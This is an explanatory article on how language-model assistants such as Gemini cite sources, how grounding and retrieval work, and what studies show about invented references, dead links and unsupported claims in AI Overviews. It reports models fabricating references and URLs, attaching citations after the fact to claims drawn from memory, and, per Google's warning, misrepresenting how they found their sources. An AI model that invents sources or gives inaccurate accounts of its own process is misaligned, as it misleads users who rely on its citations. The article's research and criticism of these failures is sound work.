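# Citations, Hallucination and Knowing When Not to Answer in Language Models

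## What do citing, grounding and pausing mean, and how is a cited answer made?

A language model is a program that picks up statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Assistants such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models. A model on its own can draw only on its training data, so companies have connected their assistants to search engines, and many answers now include links to web pages. Such a link is a citation, which points to a page where the reader can supposedly check the statement.

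Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Generating an answer after retrieval is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Grounding means basing an answer on the supplied text rather than on what the model learned in training. A model can still write from memory after a system fetches good pages, so Google's guide for website owners is a little loose in treating RAG and grounding as the same technique. Google also uses "grounding" for automated checks that compare a finished answer's claims with the pages behind them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, a trade-press account of a Google document from November 2026. A "grounded" answer may therefore be one written after a search, one based on the search results, or one whose claims the results support,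 whether or not the model used them.

The word "hallucination" is also ambiguous. It can mean a false statement that a model presents as fact, which is roughly the sense in Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, or a statement with no basis in the sources that the model received. A wrong date that a model copies from a web page is a hallucination only in the first sense, while a correct date that it gives when no page in its input contains one is a hallucination only in the second. Studies that use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the same answer is a hallucination.

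### One question, step by step

In its documentation for developers who build on Gemini, Google describes how a feature called Grounding with Google Search turns a question into a cited answer. The example question is who won Euro 2024, the European men's football championship. Once a developer has switched the feature on, the model searches, reads and cites without further instruction.

When the search tool is switched on, the model first analyses the question and decides whether to search or answer directly. Google's *GroundingMetadata*, a field-by-field reference for developers, describes a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a search is to help. In one mode, dynamic retrieval, the system uses this score to decide whether to search. In the football example, the model writes a short note that it needs the result of the final, then issues the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner".

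A single question can produce several queries, a practice that Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a user asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for which the system might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. The model writes these queries, so they can repeat assumptions in the user's question. If a user asks why something happened, the model may well search for reasons, and the procedure doesn't guarantee a search on whether it happened.

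The search engine then returns material for the model to read. Search Engine Roundtable reports that in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, this material consists of snippets (excerpts) from the ranked pages. A reader who clicks a link sees the whole page, which may include a correction or qualification that wasn't in the model's input.

The model uses these results to write its answer, in this case that Spain beat England 2–1 and so won a record fourth title. The system returns this answer with a structured record of its citations. Each entry gives a page's address and title, and the positions where the cited text begins and ends in the answer. The sentence about the result, from position 0 to 56, has an Al Jazeera page as its source, and the text about the fourth title, from 57 to 124, has a page from UEFA, the tournament's organiser. The developer's application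 turns these entries into the links that the user sees.

The layout of the record changed during 2026. In June Google still documented a single block with three main parts: the search queries, a numbered list of sources, and a list of connections linking each stretch of text to one or more of those sources. The source addresses were redirects through a Google server, while the October version shows the publishers' own addresses. Both versions leave out the passages that the model read. *GroundingMetadata* lists fields for a web page's address, title and domain, and it adds a field for the text only for documents from a developer's own collection. Someone auditing an answer from the open web can therefore see which page Google's system connected to a sentence, but the record doesn't show which words from that page the model was given.

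With older Gemini models, the record also included scores for how confident the system was that a source supported a claim. Google's cloud documentation shows an example reply from Gemini 2.0 Flash about the weekend weather in Chicago. The link for the sentence on temperatures has a score of about 0.87, and two links for the sentence on rain have scores of 0.63 and 0.65. The opening sentence, which forecasts partly cloudy skies, has no source. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the list of scores is empty, and Google tells developers to ignore it. The whole record can also be missing, for example because the sources weren't relevant enough, and Google then counts the reply as ungrounded even though the tool was on.

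### Three ways to produce a citation

The simplest method is to let the model write each citation, either a bracketed number or a full web address, as ordinary text within the answer. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, call this generation-time citation. Developers obtain it by putting instructions and examples in the prompt or by further training. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026), which proposes a training method of this type, counts producing the answer and citations in a single pass as the advantage, and notes that prompting for citations depends on the model following the required format precisely. The method guarantees little by itself, because the model predicts the citation as it does every other word. If the system has numbered the passages in the input, a program can at least confirm that a cited passage exists. An address written from memory has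 no such check. A model trained on millions of addresses can produce one that has a real newspaper's domain, a plausible date and a sensible headline but leads to no page.

What Saxena and colleagues call post-hoc citation adds links after the answer is written. A separate step takes each finished sentence and looks for a passage that matches it, either among the pages already fetched or through a new search. The link leads to a real page because the matching step picks from a list of real pages, and a good matcher will pick one that supports the sentence. But matching cannot establish that the page influenced the sentence. If a claim is true and widely known, a search will usually find support for it, wherever the model got the claim. A citation attached in this way to a claim that the model had already produced from another source, usually its training, is called a post-rationalised citation.

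Some post-hoc methods do try to trace where a sentence came from. *C$^2$-Cite* describes a family that examines the model's internal signals, such as attention patterns, the numbers that set how much weight the model gives each part of its input as it writes. These methods work on models without special training but need a second stage of computation, and *C$^2$-Cite* presents them more as tools of interpretation than as a built-in way of citing.

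Saxena and colleagues compared citing during writing with adding citations afterwards on four datasets. They found a consistent trade-off between coverage (how much of the answer has citations) and the correctness of those citations. Retrieval quality mattered most under both approaches, which makes sense because neither can cite a good page that the search didn't find.

When a system adds citations is a separate question from when it searches for evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a research survey, sorts methods that use external evidence by when they obtain it. In 58% of these methods, the system retrieves evidence before it writes, and in 18% it writes first and then looks for evidence. In 20%, the documents come with the task, as in summarising, and in 4% the system decides when to search as it writes.

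In a third method, the system first copies a passage from a source and then writes a sentence based on it. This gives the firmest guarantee of the three, because a program can compare the quotation with the page character by character and reject any that does not match. Since the quotation comes first, it can also influence what the sentence says. The main weakness is that the sentence may not follow from the quotation. For example, the system may cite a quotation that sales rose in March for a claim that they rose all year. The model can also choose a quotation that fits what it would have written anyway, and an exact quotation can still be wrong if the page is wrong.

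### Typed references and the real record

Gemini can mix two of these methods in one reply, which explains a recurring complaint among developers. Google's search system supplies the structured record, which refers to pages it found. The model writes the text and can add references of its own. A reader who sees both kinds of reference on one screen has no reason to suspect that they come from different systems.

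In *Hallucinated grounding references*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer writing as ivan_b reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reference numbers such as 25 and 29 when the record held only about ten sources. In Google's testing tool, the links from the record appeared once the reply was complete, and they worked, but the numbers the model had written beside them went as high as 11 and 13 although the list stopped at 8. ivan_b guessed that the model receives more sources than Google returns to the developer, and in a different order. Nobody outside Google can tell whether this is so, but if it is, some of those numbers may refer to pages the model had in its input, and "hallucinated" would be the wrong word for them.

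Invented addresses are a plainer failure. In *Gemini fabricating URLs, even with search grounding*, another thread on that forum, a user turned on search and told Gemini in a long, detailed prompt to use it for recent context. Gemini returned addresses of reports that did not exist, on the sites of otherwise suitable publishers. The same user had earlier got good results from search with short prompts. One possible explanation is that the model skipped the search, which the tool allows, and supplied the sources from memory. These reports come from a few users and don't show how often this happens. Still, they suggest not assuming that a page exists unless its address comes from the record. Asking Gemini how it found its sources is not a reliable check, because Google warns that the model can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

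### AI Overviews and the Gemini app

A Gemini model also writes AI Overviews, but as part of a different product. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customised model that works with the ranking of search results and with the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. Google's systems add an overview when they predict that it will help, without the user requesting one. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that users cannot turn the feature off but can filter their results to show only web links.

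For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from a single location in the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Overviews appeared for only 13.7% of all queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google says that top web results back up the overviews, yet 29.8% of the domains cited in them were absent from the first page of results for the same query. Xu and colleagues infer that Google selects sources for overviews differently from how it ranks ordinary results. Query fan-out could produce a similar figure, because a page that ranks well for a related search may not rank well for the original one.

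Google's descriptions also suggest that its models add some links during or after writing the response. Google's *AI features and your website* says that its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, and the document that Search Engine Roundtable covered says that the model writes the response from web results and then links to pages that support it. A link in an overview is therefore best read as a claim that the page supports the response, and as weak evidence of what the model read. Layout also affects which links people see. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards* (2026) relays one observer's report that Google removed the citations from desktop overviews in October 2026 and brought back three, fully visible, in November.

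Google promises less about the links in its Gemini chatbot app. Its help page *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says they "may include content that is related to parts of" the response and may lead to the user's own files or emails. Some responses have no links. A page can be related to a sentence without supporting it. An earlier edition of the help page, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, online in March 2026, described a button that searched for content similar to each statement and highlighted the matches in green. Google cautioned that the linked page was not necessarily the one the app had used. The October edition no longer describes the button.

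AI Mode, a conversational interface inside Google Search, falls between the two products. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* distinguishes it from the stand-alone Gemini chatbot. Follow-up questions to an AI Overview open in AI Mode. Google says that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques and therefore show different links, so an audit of one product does not establish how another behaves.

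### Four tests of an answer

A cited answer raises four questions: whether it is true, whether the cited page supports it, whether the model used that page, and whether the assistant should have answered. An invented example shows how the answers to these questions can differ. The Tarn Bridge in the town of Oldmere opened in 1931. The council's history page gives that year and reports that inspectors found corroded cables in 1978. A tourist page praises the view but gives no dates. A hobbyist's blog gives the opening year as 1936. One user asks when the bridge opened. Another asks why the council closed it in 1978, though the council never closed it.

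| Answer and citation | True? | Page supports it? | Model used the page? | Right to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931", taken from the council page and linked to it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "1931", recalled from training, with the council page attached afterwards | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "1931", recalled from training, linked to the tourist page | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "1936", taken from the blog, the only page the search returned | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
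| "Inspectors found corroded cables in 1978", taken from the council page, in reply to the question about the closure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A citation is faithful when the page both supports the claim and influenced the model in making it. The two answers that link "1931" to the council page look identical on the screen, and a reader who clicks will be satisfied with either. An experimenter can tell them apart only by intervening, for instance by altering the page and seeing whether the answer changes. But a careful reader who follows the link to the tourist page will find no date there and may start to doubt a year that is correct.

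A checker working sentence by sentence would find no fault with the reply about the corroded cables. Its only sentence is accurate, the page supports it, and the model actually used the page. But the reply leaves the user believing that the council closed the bridge. The assistant should have said that the closure never took place.

Such a correction is a form of pausing, which means any response that holds back a direct answer. An assistant also pauses when it declines, asks a clarifying question, reports that its sources conflict, or ends a search without an answer. Abstention is the narrower case in which the model says that it does not know or cannot answer. A model can pause too often, and over-abstention means declining a question it could have answered correctly. Whether to pause depends partly on whether the model has sufficient context, meaning retrieved text with enough information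 for a definite, plausible answer.

In May 2024, people shared an AI Overview that answered a search it should have left unanswered: "How many rocks should I eat?" Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, says that hardly anyone had searched for this before and that little serious material on it existed. However, a geological software company had republished a satirical piece on the subject on its website, and the overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked" to that page. The answer was nonsense even though the page supported it. The same post says that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate, which is true of this example only if hallucinating means giving an answer with no basis in a source.

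Google responded by improving its detection of nonsensical queries, so that no overview appears for them, and by limiting satirical content. In Search, Google can withhold the overview and still show the ordinary results. A chatbot has no list of results to fall back on, so the model has to express its pause in words.

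## Does citing sources reduce hallucination?

This question may refer to asking a model for references when it has nothing to look up, giving it retrieved text, or giving it retrieved text and requiring it to cite that text. Products tend to introduce search and links together, so if their answers improve, the improvement may be due entirely to the search.

Evidence suggests that asking a model for references from memory adds a new kind of error, the invented reference. Retrieval usually makes answers more accurate, but many mistakes remain. Hardly anyone has tested whether requiring citations helps once the model has the text, and the few relevant results suggest that it has little effect on accuracy or slightly reduces it.

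### References from memory

A model without a search tool may reproduce a paper's details exactly if they appear often in its training data. Otherwise it fills the gaps with plausible details. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

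Niimi found that GPT-4.1 reproduced a paper's bibliographic details more accurately the more often other works had cited it. For papers with more than about 1,200 citations, the details were almost word for word. Niimi uses the citation count as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can count directly. Titles and first authors were the easiest details to reproduce, journals and page numbers were harder, and years of publication stayed unreliable throughout. In one example, on a marketing topic, the model combined author names, part of a title and a journal from different real publications into a single paper that doesn't exist.

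In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models similar requests on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. A program compared the 69,557 resulting citations with three scholarly databases. The share with no confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

Many of the unmatched papers do exist, though. The program scored each citation from 0 to 100 on its title, authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. Lowering the cut-off to 65 shrinks the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and reduces the rate across all citations from about 42% to about 17%. These lower figures are a better estimate of how many references don't exist, although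 a real paper cited under a garbled title is still hard to find.

The overall rate also seems to mix two tasks. At the strict cut-off, 74.1% of citations failed to match when the prompt asked for recent work, and 55.0% failed when it asked for foundational work. Both figures are well above the 42% for the whole set, so the set must also include citations from an easier task. These most likely came from prompts that gave the models a list of papers and told them to choose five. If so, the overall rates understate how often citations fail to match when models have nothing to look up.

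Naser also tested whether models invent references without being asked for any. In this "unprompted" condition, the ten models explained the same topics in 3,030 answers, none of which contained a citation. But the instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references. The result shows that the models follow an instruction not to cite. Naser concludes that the request to cite causes the invention, but the experiment didn't test what models do when the prompt doesn't mention references. The audit also didn't check whether the explanations were true, so it doesn't show whether answers without references are more accurate than answers with them.

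In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, using prompts that differed in how strictly they demanded references. They then ran an automated check on the references. Stricter demands were associated with higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references, while looser prompts more often led to unsupported claims about concepts. If this pattern is real, demanding references shifts errors from the claims to the references, and counting only bad references would miss the unsupported claims.

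Thirty-six documents are too few to estimate the size of an effect, though they can suggest its direction. If the documents were evenly split, there were only nine per system, and fewer for each type of prompt. Some of these products can also search the web, so the results may not reflect memory alone.

A larger experiment without search suggests that the kind of demand a prompt makes matters more than how strict it is. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 questions to four models under five prompts and collected 17,443 references. When the prompt asked only for five references, their program confirmed 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's, 23.5% of GPT-4o's, and fewer than 10% from each of two small open models. When the prompt also limited the references to recent years, the confirmed share fell to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and 1.9% for GPT-4o.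 The models almost always kept to the date limit, so their lists appeared to meet the request.

Claude Sonnet did better, however, when the prompt asked for a survey of the field with eight references. The program confirmed 47.5% of them, the best result in the study. A survey lets the model cite well-known works that a date limit can rule out. Niimi's results fit this explanation, since well-known papers are the ones a model memorizes.

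A reference that a program can't confirm may still be real. Depending on the model and prompt, Zhao, Tang and Qian's program was unable to classify 36% to 61% of references as real or fabricated. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, but they couldn't settle the other 15. All five prompts asked for references, so the experiment can't show how asking for them affects an answer.

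Rates from different studies are hard to compare, even for closely related models. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models list references in 40 areas of computer science. Their program classed as invalid 14.2% of the references from DeepSeek's model, 50.9% from GPT-5, 59.5% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94.9% from Tencent's Hunyuan. Yet GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, had the lowest rate in Naser's audit. Different prompts probably explain at least part of the difference. *GhostCite* asked for blocks of 10, 20 or 30 references on a whole research area, while Naser asked for at least eight on a narrow topic and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. None of these studies covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often those models invent references.

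A model can cite a correct source and still give a wrong answer. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes a small model trained to name, from memory, the document its answer came from. In 6.2% of the examples in the paper's error analysis, the model named a correct document but gave the wrong answer.

### Invented references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four large collections of papers took in 146,932 non-existent references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. The team checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from these collections. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the excess over the failure rate from before language models came into wide use.

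By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, a collection of biology preprints, to 1.91% in SSRN, which holds mainly social science. These rates are far lower than when models are tested alone, presumably because authors supply most references themselves and discard some of the bad ones. Many papers have one or two invented references in a long list of real ones, and few have lists that are mostly invented.

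The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that collect citations automatically. This is a guess based on timing, and the rise could equally come from more people asking chatbots for references. Still, invented references became more common in print while search tools spread, which is a reason to doubt that search alone would end the problem.

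Xu, Qiu and colleagues used a smaller sample and checked every suspicious case by hand. Of 56,381 papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security, 604 contained at least one invalid reference. In 2025, 1.61% of papers had one, compared with an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. Models can't be responsible for all the invalid references, because some of the earlier papers predate ChatGPT and 136 of the 739 invalid references cited real papers but got their details wrong. Models are a more likely explanation for the increase in 2025.

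### What changes when the model has text to read

If a model lacks the answer to a question, but a search finds a page that contains it, the model can use that page instead of guessing. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) report that earlier research shows retrieval improves performance. They add that a model may still cite an irrelevant document for a claim or go beyond what the text supports.

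The best-known test of how much error remains is *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. They tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve text from legal databases before answering. The products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 did without such a database. These rates include both false answers and answers that cited a source that didn't support them. The products also differed from GPT-4 in more than their access to legal texts, so retrieval may not explain all of the improvement. Both companies have had more than two years to change their tools, so the results may not describe the current versions, but the study showed that a professional database and citations don't guarantee a sound answer.

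Xu, Qiu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by switching search on and off for each of their 13 models, and found no consistent effect on the rate of invalid references. This is surprising, because a search engine could in principle confirm that a paper exists. However, the experiment seems to have switched on web search and an instruction to reason step by step together, since the 28,800 references planned for each model work out to 120 for each combination of 40 research areas, three block sizes and only two settings. If one addition helped and the other did harm, the comparison would hide both effects.

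The task may also have been poorly suited to search. The prompt required thirty papers, and a single web search on a whole research area is unlikely to return that many with full details. A model that finds only eight will make up the rest from memory. Search could therefore still help a great deal on a narrow factual question, which one good page can answer.

Search didn't make the models good at spotting invalid references either. Xu, Qiu and colleagues gave each model 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked it to identify the invalid ones with search enabled. The average accuracy was 38%, lower than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

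Another way to measure the remaining error is to check whether the links in cited answers work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected 53,090 links from ten systems' answers to a set of research questions. Eight of the systems were models with search, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The researchers tried to open each link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If a dead link had no archived copy, they classed it as hallucinated, meaning that the page had probably never existed.

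| System | Links per question | Links that did not open | Links that apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 3.0–24.3 (range for all eight search models) | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |

Across all ten systems, between 3% and 13% of links had apparently never existed. At the rates in the table, a typical report from Google's agent would contain about 15 such links, and one from OpenAI's agent would contain one or two. When Rao and colleagues pooled the results, the rate was 10.7% for the agents and 4.8% for the search models. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the search models. The difference between the two agents is more informative than the pooled figures because it suggests that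 an agent's design matters more than how much it searches.

Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may be limited to citing addresses it has visited, while Google's may blend parts of several addresses as it writes. They can't test this because they have no access to either system. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. Real pages sometimes disappear, so if these models had copied all their links from search results, we would expect a few of the dead links to point to pages that once existed. The pattern suggests that the models generated some addresses from memory, though each model produced only about 300 to 400 links.

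The archive is an imperfect test of whether a page ever existed. Parts of the web were never archived, so a real page from those parts would count as invented once it went offline. Rao and colleagues present their rates as lower bounds, but this error would raise them. The test also doesn't check content, so a working link passes even if the page is irrelevant or full of errors.

On a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, newer models still gave dead links. The share of links that were dead was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini also gave the fewest links, about 11 per question, compared with 28 for Claude and 46 for GPT-5.1. Three models are too few to show that longer lists have a higher share of dead links, but a long list is clearly no sign of quality. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine, where readers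 may have the most to lose.

Even when a model is given the right documents, it may overlook most of them. In one of their tests, Yeginbergen and colleagues gave two small open models about five documents for each biomedical question. The first two documents received 81.8% of the models' citations, compared with about 40% if the citations had been spread evenly. The answer may therefore omit a fact that appears only in the fourth document. Retrieved text can also make a model less likely to answer "I don't know".

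### Requiring citations when the text is already there

To test whether requiring citations improves accuracy, an experimenter must have the same model answer the same questions from the same passages twice, once with an instruction to cite every claim and once without. Someone would then remove the citations and judge which set of answers contains fewer false statements, and any difference would come from the instruction to cite.

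Requiring a model to cite sources could make it hallucinate less or more. A model that must attach a passage to every sentence may stay closer to the passages and leave out claims it can't place. But it must also produce correctly formatted citation markers as it writes, which could make the answer worse. The requirement may also just shorten the answer. An answer with fewer claims will usually contain fewer errors but also tell the reader less.

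The usual measuring tools come from ALCE, which Gao and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) and describe as the first automatic benchmark for answers with citations. ALCE scores an answer's correctness separately from the quality of its citations, so it can in principle show when a method improves one but harms the other.

*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) explains that ALCE measures correctness differently for each of its three sets of questions. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions with several right answers, and the score is the share of those answers that the response includes. QAMPARI questions require lists, and a response gets full marks for recall once it includes five correct items. ELI5 contains open questions that need an explanation. One model breaks a reference answer into small claims,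 and another checks whether the response implies each of them. ALCE also scores citations on recall, which measures whether the cited passages fully support what the response states, and precision, which detects irrelevant citations.

These correctness scores are a weak measure of hallucination because they mainly reward a response for what it includes. A response that contains both the right answer and a false sentence may lose little or nothing. An experiment that used only these scores could show that citing sources reduces a model's correct content and still miss a fall in false content. Gao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The claims for ELI5 may not cover every good answer, and the program that checks citations can't recognise partial support.

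*C²-Cite*, the training method that produces an answer and its citations in one pass, reports a comparison close to the one needed to answer this question. An earlier method, SynSciQA++, gave less correct answers when it generated citations than when it didn't. The paper suggests that citation markers may disturb the writing patterns a model has already learned and draw its attention to symbols at the expense of content, but it doesn't test this explanation separately. The researchers also have an interest in the finding, because their own method is meant to remove the problem.

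Results in the same paper suggest that citing well and answering well are loosely connected. When the researchers removed one component of their system, the citation score on ELI5 fell by about 30% and the correctness score by about 10%. On QAMPARI, the citation score fell by about 12% and the correctness score by about 38%. Both scores fell on both datasets, but the size of the drop in citation quality did not predict the size of the drop in correctness.

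Yeginbergen and colleagues came closest to the full experiment. They used fixed documents known to contain the evidence and compared answers with and without citations. Their models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, are much smaller than those behind commercial assistants. They measured correctness for yes/no questions, but for the others they measured how much the wording overlapped with a reference answer, and a false answer can share most of its words with a true one.

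The researchers' prompts didn't always produce citations. The models tended to leave them out on yes/no questions, and the researchers report that this inflated the scores of the version that relied on prompting alone. That version's advantage disappeared once the system enforced citations. Anyone who repeats the experiment will need to check that the answers in the citing group contain citations. Otherwise, they will be comparing two groups that barely differ.

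*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identified components inside a model that contribute to producing a citation, then strengthened or weakened their signals while the model answered factual questions. Strengthening them restored more than 90% of missing citations with a negligible effect on whether the answer was correct. Weakening another set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, a small sample, with a minor loss of correctness. If citing can be increased without changing the answer, the two must be at least partly separate processes, and more citations shouldn't be expected to make answers more accurate. But instructing a model to cite may work differently from changing its internal signals, because an instruction can also affect what the model includes in its answer.

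An instruction can change what a system includes if it is worded for that purpose. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports an experiment with AI-Q, a deep research system, in which researchers told the coordinating component not to use information without citations. Unlike the usual "cite your sources", this instruction tells the system to leave material out, not just to label it. Citation-related errors by this component fell from 70% to 60%, and citation precision improved by a few percentage points. The sources therefore supported the report modestly better, but the measurements don't establish whether the report became more accurate.

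Together, these experiments give no good reason to think that requiring citations makes answers more accurate when the source text stays the same, but they don't rule it out. No published experiment seems to have tested the models that now power Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude with the full comparison needed to answer the question. Such a test wouldn't be expensive. A few hundred questions, a fixed set of passages for each, and two prompts, one requiring citations and one not, would be enough for a first answer, provided that people judged the false statements as well as the correct ones.

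### Can readers do the correcting?

A defender of citations could accept all this and still argue that their purpose is to let readers find mistakes. Footnotes in a history book do this, even though they don't make the historian more accurate at the moment of writing. On this view, a cited answer is better than an uncited one with exactly the same errors.

The reply is right about what citations can do, but they help readers only under certain conditions. The link has to open, and in the tests by Rao and colleagues between 5% and 18% of links didn't. The reader also has to be able to detect the error from the page. Someone who follows the link can see that an assistant misread a good page, provided they can find the passage and understand it. But if the page itself is false and the assistant repeats it accurately, the page will match the answer and the reader won't find the error there.

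Readers also have to check the citations. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 cited claims are false, a reader opens one link in five, and the linked page exposes the error half the time. On average, the reader will catch one of the ten false claims. If the presence of links also leads the reader to accept two false claims they would otherwise have doubted, the citations have left them worse off. A link's value therefore depends on how it affects trust as well as on whether it works.

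Most invented references go undetected in scientific publishing, even though the readers are experts and an index can show whether a paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint server, although the moderators don't set out to check reference lists. The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

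If one reader checks a published paper's references and reports a false one, the journal can correct it for all later readers. Google likewise acted on the AI Overview about eating rocks after people shared it. But a chatbot usually writes its answer for one person. If that person doesn't open the link, nobody else will, and catching a mistake helps only that person.

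## How often do the pages that Gemini and other assistants cite support their answers?

In the largest audit of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages supported about nine claims in ten. But an overview contains about a dozen claims, so more than half of the overviews had at least one that the cited pages didn't support. The Gemini app did far worse than its competitors on news questions in 2025, partly because many of its answers had no usable links. Yet a Gemini model ranked first in a test where models had to mark the evidence in documents they were given.

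### AI Overviews, claim by claim

Xu and colleagues audited AI Overviews using 55,393 queries from Google Trends, Google's public record of searches that are popular or rising. Just over half of the queries were about sport. The queries produced 7,583 overviews, and a program saved each one in full, along with the text of the pages it cited. The median overview cited eight pages.

A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each overview into factual claims. For instance, it split one sentence about the 2026 NFL Draft into a claim about the dates and city and another about the venues. Next, the model compared each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels. The researchers excluded 92 overviews that had no claims or no readable pages, which left 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

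| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support the claim in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars ceremony will end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival |
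| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |

Xu and colleagues count the omitted, incorrect and ambiguous claims as unsupported, and together these make up 11.0% of the total. Some may still be true, and the one about AXS may well be.

The audit's standard was lenient in two ways. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the nearest link led to a different page, so someone who opens only the nearest link may find support less often than the audit did. Vague support also counted. In the Oscars example, the page that mentioned 10:30 was about the 2025 ceremony.

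Two reviewers checked each step by hand. In a sample of 100 overviews, they found fault with only 24 of the 1,379 claims the model had extracted, and none of the 24 misrepresented the overview. However, the model had missed 273 other facts, and the audit can't show whether the cited pages support those at the same rate. To check the labels, the reviewers examined 20 of each kind and agreed with 98 out of 100. In the other two, the model had judged the overview too favourably. The reviewers agreed with all 60 labels that marked a failure, so false alarms probably don't explain much of the 11%. The sample is less informative about failures the model overlooked, because it included only 20 of the nearly 83,000 claims labelled clear.

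Social media creates a bigger uncertainty, because the researchers didn't collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which account for about 14% of the links. If a claim came from a YouTube video and no other cited page mentioned it, the model labelled it "omitted". About 60% of the omitted and incorrect claims were in overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

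That assumption is very generous because it counts even claims that another cited page contradicts as supported. For those claims, a video that agreed with the overview would only mean that the sources conflict. Counting only the claims that the cited pages omit as supported would lower the unsupported share to about 6.7%.

Some pages also changed before the program saved them. Only 48% of claims were supported in the climate category, where most claims were about the weather. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the program sometimes saved the linked weather page hours or days later. Climate supplied under 2% of the overviews, so it has little effect on the total. In the other categories, the supported share ranged from 77% for jobs and education, which included searches about school closures, to 95% for health. The health figure is based on only 74 overviews.

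In Xu and colleagues' averages for each category, claims tended to be better supported where the cited websites were more credible. They scored websites from 0 to 1 for credibility, and the cited pages averaged 0.732. The five categories with the best-supported claims all score above that average. Technology, shopping, and jobs and education are near the bottom for support, and their credibility scores are between 0.62 and 0.69. These categories differ in other ways too, so the pattern doesn't show that better sources cause better support. The paper's abstract describes source quality and claim support as largely independent, which would mean that Google can't fix unsupported claims simply by citing better sites. But Xu and colleagues report no direct test of this, and their category averages make it hard to accept without one.

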